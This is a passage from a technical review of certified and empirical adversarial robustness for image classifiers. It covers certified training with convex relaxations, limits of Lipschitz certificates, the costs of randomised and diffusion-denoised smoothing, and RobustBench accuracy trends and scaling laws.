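| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

Training with hBox produced a worse network than training with intervals because of the optimiser, not the certifier. hBox's bounds are provably tighter than interval bounds, so hBox certifies every input that intervals certify on the same network. A perfect optimiser using hBox would therefore do at least as well as one using intervals.

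Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training loss, one of which is continuity. Suppose a network outputs 1 + max(0, x + w), where x is between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. When w is slightly below zero, CROWN uses 0 as the neuron's lower line, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly above zero, CROWN uses x + w instead, and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The optimiser follows the slope of the loss, which does not reflect the drop ahead. The loss is also discontinuous for hBox and CROWN-IBP (R), but not for intervals or DeepZ.

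The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ's slope λ is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights, and later layers multiply such ratios together. DeepZ's bounds therefore become ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 2 × 3^B × M^(B+1), where M is the number of units per layer and B is the number of further blocks of layers. With M = 100 and B = 3, the degree can reach 5.4 billion, compared with 1 for intervals. This degree is a worst case, but losses built from such ratios tend to have many poor local optima where training can get stuck.

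Jovanović and colleagues separated the effects of discontinuity and tightness by deliberately widening the interval bounds in two ways, one continuous and one with jumps. The version with jumps was always tighter. At one setting, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST, while the version with jumps reached 78.3% with few jumps but only 11.3%, about the level of guessing, with very many. Tightness therefore helps, but enough discontinuity cancels the benefit. When the researchers tried to repair the existing relaxations, improving one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat plain intervals.

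### Remedies for the optimiser

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss instead of changing the relaxation. It averages the loss over random Gaussian changes to the network's weights, which removes the jumps. One version uses only the loss value, so it works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. The other uses the gradient and is much faster. With smoothing, tight relaxations beat the best earlier methods in many comparisons on the same architecture, which is good evidence that the paradox comes from the optimiser.

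Most recent methods keep intervals and mix them with adversarial training. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average,

(1 − α) × loss on the attacked input + α × loss on the interval bounds.

Neither quantity is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. This is not a problem, because only the final certificate has to be sound, and a separate verifier produces it.

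AD-CERT changes the first term. It trains the network to give attacked inputs the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the originals. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the target gap between the two scores is ln 8, or about 2.1, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps pushing the gap wider without limit. CC-DIST, an earlier method, copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. Melis and colleagues give these results for CIFAR-10:

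| Method | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 12 points higher and its certified accuracy 9 points higher than with intervals alone, so neither the data nor the need for a proof made the lower accuracy of intervals unavoidable. At 8/255, standard accuracy has risen by 5 to 7 points, but certified accuracy has barely changed.

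Even the newer methods show some tension between accuracy and certifiability. Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST and AD-CERT with the same teacher and settings at 2/255. CC-DIST had higher standard accuracy (81.0% against 79.2%) and higher empirical robust accuracy (70.0% against 68.4%), but its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower. They note that further tuning of CC-DIST might narrow this gap. As they reduced the weight α on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, standard and empirical robust accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

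### Losses that attacks can measure

Low certified accuracy might only mean that the certifier misses robust inputs. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, excluded this explanation by attacking both kinds of network with a strong version of AutoAttack and ignoring certificates altogether. For CIFAR-10, the table compares adversarial training with whichever certified method had the highest empirical robust accuracy:

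| Norm and radius | Adversarial: standard | Adversarial: empirical robust | Certified: standard | Certified: empirical robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83% | 62% | 66% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 81% | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 76% | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 83% | 61% | 43% | 37% |

Certified training had lower standard accuracy than adversarial training in all four comparisons, and lower robust accuracy in three. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 points of standard accuracy and 20 points of robust accuracy. Certified training was more robust only on MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.3, the best certified method reached 94.2% empirical robust accuracy and 98.5% standard accuracy, compared with 90.5% and 99.2% for adversarial training.

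The certified methods in this comparison date from 2018 to 2021. Newer methods have closed much of the robust gap at small radii, as the four-point difference between AD-CERT and its teacher at 2/255 indicates. The paradox also does not appear in every setting compared, since the tightest relaxation trained the best certified network in the ℓ2 norm, and in the ℓ∞ norm at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to unstable neurons, since relaxations are exact for all the others. When many neurons are unstable, the bounds describe a region much larger than the one the adversary can reach. If this region extends past the correct boundary, training penalises correct predictions. The result is over-regularisation, a constraint so strict that the network can no longer fit the data well.

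They tested the idea on two concentric spheres in 10 dimensions, 20 apart. The adversary could move points by 5 along a limited number of fixed directions. A boundary halfway between the spheres is 10 from each, so a classifier can be robust here without losing accuracy. As they allowed the adversary more directions, certified training fell behind adversarial training by up to 25 points of standard accuracy and 45 points of robust accuracy, and the number of unstable neurons rose. They could not vary that number on its own, so the evidence that it causes the loss is correlational.

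Part of the over-regularisation comes from requiring the same radius at every input. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) instead trains the network on each image at the largest radius that interval bounds can currently certify, up to a fixed maximum. On CIFAR-10, at 75% standard accuracy, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for a strong method with a shared radius. On Tiny ImageNet, at 38% standard accuracy, it was 14% compared with 7%. Small radii also raise the average, however, so these results don't show that more images are certifiable at 8/255.

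### Corners that a Lipschitz certificate cannot round

A Lipschitz certificate first requires the network's Lipschitz constant, which is hard to find. The usual upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, which can be far larger than the true constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this bound in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has constant 2 and the product is 4. This looseness comes from the certifier, and designers can avoid it in the ℓ2 norm by using layers that preserve lengths, such as rotations.

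Leino found a limit that remains even when the constant is exact. His completeness theorem covers Lipschitz functions in general, but most certifiable networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of flat pieces joined at edges. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂),

with the classifier answering 1 if f is positive and 0 otherwise. The boundary consists of two half-lines that meet in a right angle at the origin. The Lipschitz constant of f is 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so the certifier approves an input when f is at least ε in size. At the input (0.8ε, 0.8ε), the nearest boundary point is the corner itself, 1.13ε away, so the classifier is robust there. But f is only 0.8ε, and the input gets no certificate.

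The certified frontier consists of the inputs that the certifier barely approves. It is a level curve of f, so it has a corner too, whereas the true robust frontier curves around the boundary's corner at distance ε. The certifier approves nothing in the square of side ε between the two axes, although only the inputs within ε of the corner lack robustness. These inputs fill a quarter disc, or π/4 ≈ 0.79 of the square.

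In d dimensions, where d perpendicular faces meet at the corner, the share of the uncertified cube that really lacks robustness is

π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) × 2^d),

where Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even. For d = 10 this is π⁵/(120 × 1,024) ≈ 0.0025. The certifier therefore rejects a cube in which 99.75% of the inputs are robust, some of them at more than three times the required radius. This is a calculation about volume, and how much accuracy it costs depends on how often real images lie near such corners.

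Leino tested the effect by training networks on two-dimensional points at distance ε from a boundary with a right-angled corner. Two hidden neurons can represent that boundary, and every point is robust with respect to it. Networks with 2 and with 20 hidden neurons could not certify all the points and made the corner blunter. This brought the certified and robust frontiers closer together but moved the boundary away from its best position. Only a network with 200 hidden neurons, 100 times the minimum, came close to certifying every point.

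When a network is too small to round its level curves, training changes the decision boundary. This could explain why certified networks lose standard accuracy rather than only failing to certify many robust images.

The factor of 100 may be partly due to the optimiser and the single hidden layer. Suppose f is replaced by the largest of 11 weighted sums of x₁ and x₂, with weights (cos θ, sin θ) for θ = 0°, 9°, 18°, …, 90°. The boundary and the Lipschitz constant stay the same, but the method now certifies every input on the positive side that is at least 1.003ε from the boundary. So in two dimensions, a network deep enough to take the maximum of its pieces needs few of them, but in many dimensions there are far more directions to cover.

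Leino adds that training rounds the level curves only near training images, so a test image near another corner may not be certified even if the network is robust there. He proposes smooth activation functions, which would remove this limit by changing the architecture. Randomised smoothing already produces curved boundaries.

### Why common Lipschitz networks fail in the ℓ∞ norm

The function max(x₁, x₂) has no such problem in the ℓ∞ norm, where the inputs within ε of the corner fill the whole square and the certificate is exact. But the most common kind of Lipschitz network cannot compute this maximum. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which every unit takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights total at most 1, and then applies an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1. These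 rules guarantee that the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Zhang and colleagues considered data made of strings of d zeros and ones. Any two different strings are exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so some function with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies every string at radius 1/2. They proved that for simple tasks such as OR, where the label is 1 if the string contains at least one 1, no network of this common kind can certify the data beyond radius 1/(2d).

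For OR, a short argument gives the limit. Start from the string of all zeros and consider the d strings that contain a single 1:

1. Changing the i-th coordinate from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer unit by at most the size of its i-th weight. Added up over the d strings, the changes in any one unit total at most 1.
2. A unit in the next layer averages these changes with weights that total at most 1, so its own changes also total at most 1. The same holds for every later layer.
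3. The final score's changes therefore total at most 1, so for at least one string the score changes by at most 1/d.
4. The score must be negative for the string of zeros and positive for this one. One of the two is then at most 1/(2d) from zero, and with constant 1 that is the largest radius the certificate can cover.

For d = 784, the limit is 0.0006, about a sixth of one step of 1/255. More layers, more units or a better optimiser don't help. The limit comes from the architecture, because the classes are well separated and the certificate is exact for max(x) − 1/2, where max(x) is the largest coordinate. An ordinary ReLU network can compute a maximum, but only with weights that break the rule and make the layer-by-layer bound too large.

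The remedy is to build maxima and similar operations into the units. Networks of "MaxMin" units, which sort pairs of values, can represent such functions, but Zhang and colleagues proved that some of these functions require a depth that grows in proportion to d. In ℓ∞-distance networks, each unit measures the ℓ∞ distance from its input to a stored vector, and two layers are enough for every task on strings of zeros and ones. Zhang and colleagues combined the two designs in SortNet. In Melis and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, SortNet has higher standard accuracy (54.8%) and certified accuracy (40.4%) than AD-CERT at 8/255, so the accuracy loss that remained after training of ReLU networks improved was not all due to the data. At 2/255, SortNet is less accurate than AD-CERT on both measures.

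## Whether randomised smoothing costs accuracy

Interval bounds, relaxations and Lipschitz bounds all constrain the network they certify. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and adds random noise to its input instead. The network then has to classify noisy images, and the noise may hide what distinguishes one class from another.

### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate on which later methods build. It covers a new, smoothed classifier made from any existing one, the base classifier. Certifying an input takes four steps:

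1. Make about 100 noisy copies of the input by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Take the label that the base classifier gives most often as the answer.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. The bound may be wrong with a small chosen probability, such as 0.001.
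4. If p is above 1/2, certify the answer for every ℓ2 change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", p is about 98.9% and the certified radius is about 1.1.

The proof for two classes asks which base classifier would be the worst. When an adversary moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all base classifiers that give the label to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most votes has a straight boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to

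Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this worst case is possible, no certificate based on p alone can cover a larger radius.

The proof behind randomised smoothing assumes nothing about the base classifier, so training doesn't have to simplify the network to make its robustness provable. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a certified training method based on convex relaxations, using the same small network for both. Smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images at all but the smallest radii, and they attribute this to over-regularisation in the other method.

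### Why large radii need large noise

Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true probability may be slightly below 1. With a failure probability of 0.001, the best lower bound is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8. The certified radius therefore can't exceed 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. Using ten million copies raises the cap only to 4.8σ, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

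On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues had 67% standard accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but it couldn't certify any image at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 12% of images at radius 3, and its standard accuracy was 44%. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 1 is as large as the difference between black and white.)

### A shape that noise leaves alone and one that it hides

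How much accuracy the noise costs depends on the shape of the classes. Take two points on opposite sides of a straight boundary, each at distance r from it. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, so each point keeps its label with probability Φ(r/σ). The certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(Φ(r/σ)) = r,

the true distance to the boundary, for any σ and in any number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues prove this for every two-class linear classifier. Sampling takes away only a little. With σ = r and 100,000 copies, the certificate covers about 0.985r.

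The result is very different for the earlier example in which class A is the origin and class B is the sphere of radius 2r around it. The following calculation doesn't come from a published paper. It uses 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

1. Certifying radius r with 100,000 copies requires σ to be at least r/3.8, or about 0.26r.
2. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, about σ√d. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, call this the "thin shell" phenomenon. Here the length is about 14.54r, so that is how far a noisy copy of the origin lies from the origin.
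3. The noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction. By Pythagoras, a noisy copy of a B input is therefore about √(14.54² + 2²) × r = 14.68r from the origin.
4. The two distances differ by 0.14r, but each varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.19r.

Since B is spread evenly in all directions, only distance from the origin helps identify the class of a noisy copy. The best distance threshold correctly labels about 64% of the copies from each class. That majority is enough for the smoothed classifier to label every input correctly, but the certified radius is only about 0.1r.

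Certifying the origin at the full radius r requires the base classifier to answer A on almost all noisy copies of the origin. At this noise level, any base classifier that does so also answers A on nearly all noisy copies of B inputs, so the smoothed classifier labels fewer than 0.3% of B inputs correctly. More noise makes the copies even harder to tell apart.

Less noise helps up to a point. With σ at about 0.08r, smoothing can certify both classes at 0.30r. Certifying both at 0.5r would require even less noise and, because of the sampling cap, about 10^38 noisy copies of each input. The function ‖x‖ − r certifies the full radius with a single evaluation, so this loss comes from the method of proof rather than the data.

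### Shrinking regions in trained networks

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that if a base classifier gives one of two labels only inside a ball of radius R, that label disappears from the smoothed classifier once σ exceeds R√(2/d). If the base classifier in the example used a ball of radius r around the origin, the smoothed classifier would predict B everywhere once σ exceeded 0.026r, a tenth of the noise needed to certify r. The calculation above avoided this by placing the base classifier's boundary much further out, at about 14.6r.

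Mohapatra and colleagues show that, with two classes, even an unbounded region shrinks under enough noise if it is contained in a half-space and is not itself a half-space.

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not label noisy ones correctly. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that this training also expands the decision regions of compact classes, but only partly offsets the shrinking caused by smoothing. They measured accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class after training and smoothing with the same noise level. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1, accuracy fell from 94% to 73% for the best class and from 67% to 22% for the worst. The 2021 paper *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calls this gap between classes a serious fairness issue.

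More noise eventually reduces robustness as well. The average certified radius of correctly classified images kept rising, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But with misclassified images counted as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

### Small changes to every pixel

An ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so the simplest way to get an ℓ∞ certificate is to divide the ℓ2 radius by √d. Certifying ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on 224 × 224 ImageNet images. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ must then be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, where it is more than three times the full range of a pixel.

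Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that if every pixel gets independent noise from the same distribution, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of these values. Raising each value by ε raises the sum by εd, but if the noise on each value has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The size of the attack relative to the noise therefore grows in proportion to √d.

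In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the limit to noise that may be correlated between pixels. If a noise distribution certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, its variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to d. They conclude that the noise will obscure the content of large enough images.

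That conclusion is too pessimistic where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Suppose a program first shrinks the image by averaging blocks of pixels, then smooths the small version. Changing each original pixel by at most ε changes each average by at most ε, so a certificate for the small image also covers the large one. Only the small image's number of dimensions then matters. The shrinking reduces accuracy only if the classes differ in details that the averaging removes. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary. This method would not help with the sphere, which extends equally in every direction.

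A similar-looking limit for the ℓ2 norm is less serious. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound by Wu and colleagues that limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension, which is above the sampling cap.

### Removing the noise before classifying

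Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reduced the loss of accuracy by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover pictures from Gaussian noise, removes the noise in a single step, and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

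The table gives certified accuracy, with the standard accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets. The middle column shows the best of the other earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues compared. Their own CIFAR-10 figures come from a classifier that they trained further on denoised images.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
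|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| ImageNet, 1 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| ImageNet, 2 | 19% (44%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| ImageNet, 3 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% (75%) | 74.9% | 79.3% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% (75%) | 63.4% | 65.5% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 22% (66%) | 39.8% | 35.5% (81.5%) |

The ImageNet classifier had 88.6% accuracy without any noise, so smoothing with σ = 0.25 cost it about 6 points.

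Some of the improvement comes from larger classifiers and extra training images. To control for both, Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. After further training on denoised images, it still reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method without extra data.

The CIFAR-10 results also appear to conflict with Zhang and Sun's claim that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers all such changes. Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracies of 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at radius 0.5 for the same network, and linear interpolation gives about 69% at 0.435. This estimate is above the claimed limit, although the network's certificates are probabilistic.

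The method is weaker at large radii because a diffusion model may add features of the wrong class when it denoises a very noisy image. Repeating the standard denoising step makes this worse, since each step adds new random noise. With σ = 1, a sampler that adds no noise raised the smaller classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, so much of the accuracy lost at this noise level was recoverable. However, this sampler needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

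A denoiser can't restore information that the noise has destroyed. In the sphere example, no combination of denoiser and classifier could label more than 64% of the noisy copies correctly in both classes. The gains on photographs show that the noisy images still contained information that earlier base classifiers had not used.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) traced another part of the loss to the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones the classifier was trained on. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, so a given error does more harm at high noise levels. They searched for noise that makes the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, and trained the classifier on those images. This gave the highest certified accuracy reported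 until then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### A different noise level for each image

Most smoothing methods use the same σ for every image, although the σ that gives the largest certificate varies widely between images. Choosing σ separately for each image is risky, because an adversary might change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. A first smoothed model picks σ and certifies that small changes to the image won't alter its choice. A second smoothed model classifies the image with that σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

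On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy by 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Inference took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. Part of the usual trade-off between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large radii therefore came from using one noise level for every input.

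### The price in computation

Brau and colleagues say the two main drawbacks of smoothing are the amount of computation it needs and its probabilistic guarantee, since a Lipschitz network provides an exact certificate in one pass. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies of the image, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

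Denoising adds to the computing time. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies a second on one A100 graphics processor, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet they used 10,000 copies and report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate takes about four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

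Newer methods are faster. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network to denoise and classify in a single step, and reports much less computation at inference than earlier diffusion-based methods and better certified accuracy, especially at larger radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates how the noise spreads through the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on both datasets.

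The probabilistic guarantee is a smaller problem than the computation. Cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 100,000 copies, lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, according to the formula for the sampling cap. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues, however, that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more copies.

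## What trained models have achieved

Image classifiers have become both more accurate and more robust since 2018, so the data did not force all of the earlier trade-off. Changing one training setting for a given network still usually raises either robustness or standard accuracy and lowers the other. The best robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images than the best ordinary networks do. Both patterns could come from a limit in the data, or from networks and training methods that still fall short of that limit.

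### Higher scores on both measures

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack, and a lower figure if someone has found a stronger attack. In its ranking for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues has 87.1% standard and 44.0% empirical robust accuracy. The network in first place, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, has 93.7% and 73.7%. It was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

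Much of the improvement comes from training on millions of images that a diffusion model generates in the style of CIFAR-10, along with the 50,000 real photographs. The entries below all use the same design, WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters.

| Year | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
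| 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The 2023 network used half as many generated images as its predecessor but scored about 4.5 points higher on both measures, so image quality matters as well as quantity.

Other details of training also changed between these entries. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of generated images by training the same design repeatedly and varying only the share of those images. The design was a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. Trained on real photographs alone, it had 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack. With 90% generated images, standard accuracy rose to 94.4% and robust accuracy to 73.8%.

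Both measures rose by 17 points, so a shortage of training examples had been limiting both. The effect is probably smaller for other architectures, because transformers need unusually many examples.

Wu and colleagues' largest transformer beats the top-ranked network on both measures, although RobustBench does not list it. The table below compares leading results on several datasets. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and are for a large transformer with MeanSparse, a filter added to a network after training.

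| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | First on RobustBench | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |
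| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Transformer with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet robust accuracy may be too high because it was measured only with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, adding the MeanSparse filter to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its AutoAttack score from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the filter lowered the score to 73.1%, erasing the apparent gain. Wang (2024) points out in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that larger networks have also helped on ImageNet.

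### What tuning a single network does

TRADES, the training method that most of these networks use, has a weight that sets how strongly training penalises a change in the output under attack. Wu and colleagues varied this weight for one of their smaller transformers:

| TRADES weight | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
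| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Increasing the weight from 2 to 3 lowers standard accuracy by 0.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.1 points. Increasing it further lowers both. In the original TRADES experiments, however, increasing the weight from 1 to 5 improved robust accuracy.

So the trade-off has almost disappeared in this range of weights, but it must reappear at lower weights if making this transformer robust reduces its accuracy at all. At a weight of zero, TRADES is ordinary training, which produces a network with almost no robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues don't report the same transformer's accuracy when trained this way on the same images.

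Combining two networks is another way to trade standard accuracy against robust accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, it has 83.1% standard and 41.8% robust accuracy. That is almost 8 points more standard accuracy than the first-placed single network and less than one point less robust accuracy, so a single robust network can fall well short of the standard accuracy achievable at nearly the same robustness.

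### The remaining gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which doesn't show how much accuracy the new network loses relative to an ordinary one. Bunzel calculated this loss for all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings, using several baselines. These included the best ordinary network of any design on a public leaderboard, and an ordinary network of the same design as the robust one, or of a related design if Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one.

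These are the average gaps in standard accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset, norm and radius | Robust networks | Behind the matched design | Behind it, exact matches only | Behind the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

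Comparing networks of the same design better measures how much accuracy robust training loses, since the best ordinary network may have a better design. But about half of the design matches are approximate. For WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel substitutes a smaller network with 95.3% accuracy, below the 96.0% given for the much smaller WideResNet-28-10. Even when the designs match exactly, the difference depends on the ordinary network's training. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with only 94.8% accuracy.

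The training data also differed, since many of the robust networks learned from millions of generated images and the published ordinary baselines generally did not. Extra images helped the ordinary network of Raghunathan and colleagues too, so training the baselines on the same images might widen the gap.

Averages over all years are also a poor guide to the newest networks, because they include a 2020 certified network with 44.7% standard accuracy and four defences that attacks have since reduced to less than 2% robust accuracy. The average robust ImageNet network published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of the time, while the average one published in 2024 was about 14 points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the difference fell from 12 points in 2019 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024.

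The best transformer of Wu and colleagues reaches 95.8% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost as high as the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in 2016. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5%, so the gap is at least 3.7 points. Nobody has shown whether the data or the training method is responsible.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much further larger networks and more generated images could take adversarial training. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas to the loss on the test set. The loss combined errors on ordinary and attacked images. In one of the formulas, a network with N parameters and D training images has a loss of

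A/Nᵃ + B(1 + q)ˢ/Dᵇ + E(1 + q)ᵗ,

where q measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains however large either becomes. This floor is 0.56 with one of the better generators (q = 1.76) and 0.48 with a perfect one (q = 0).

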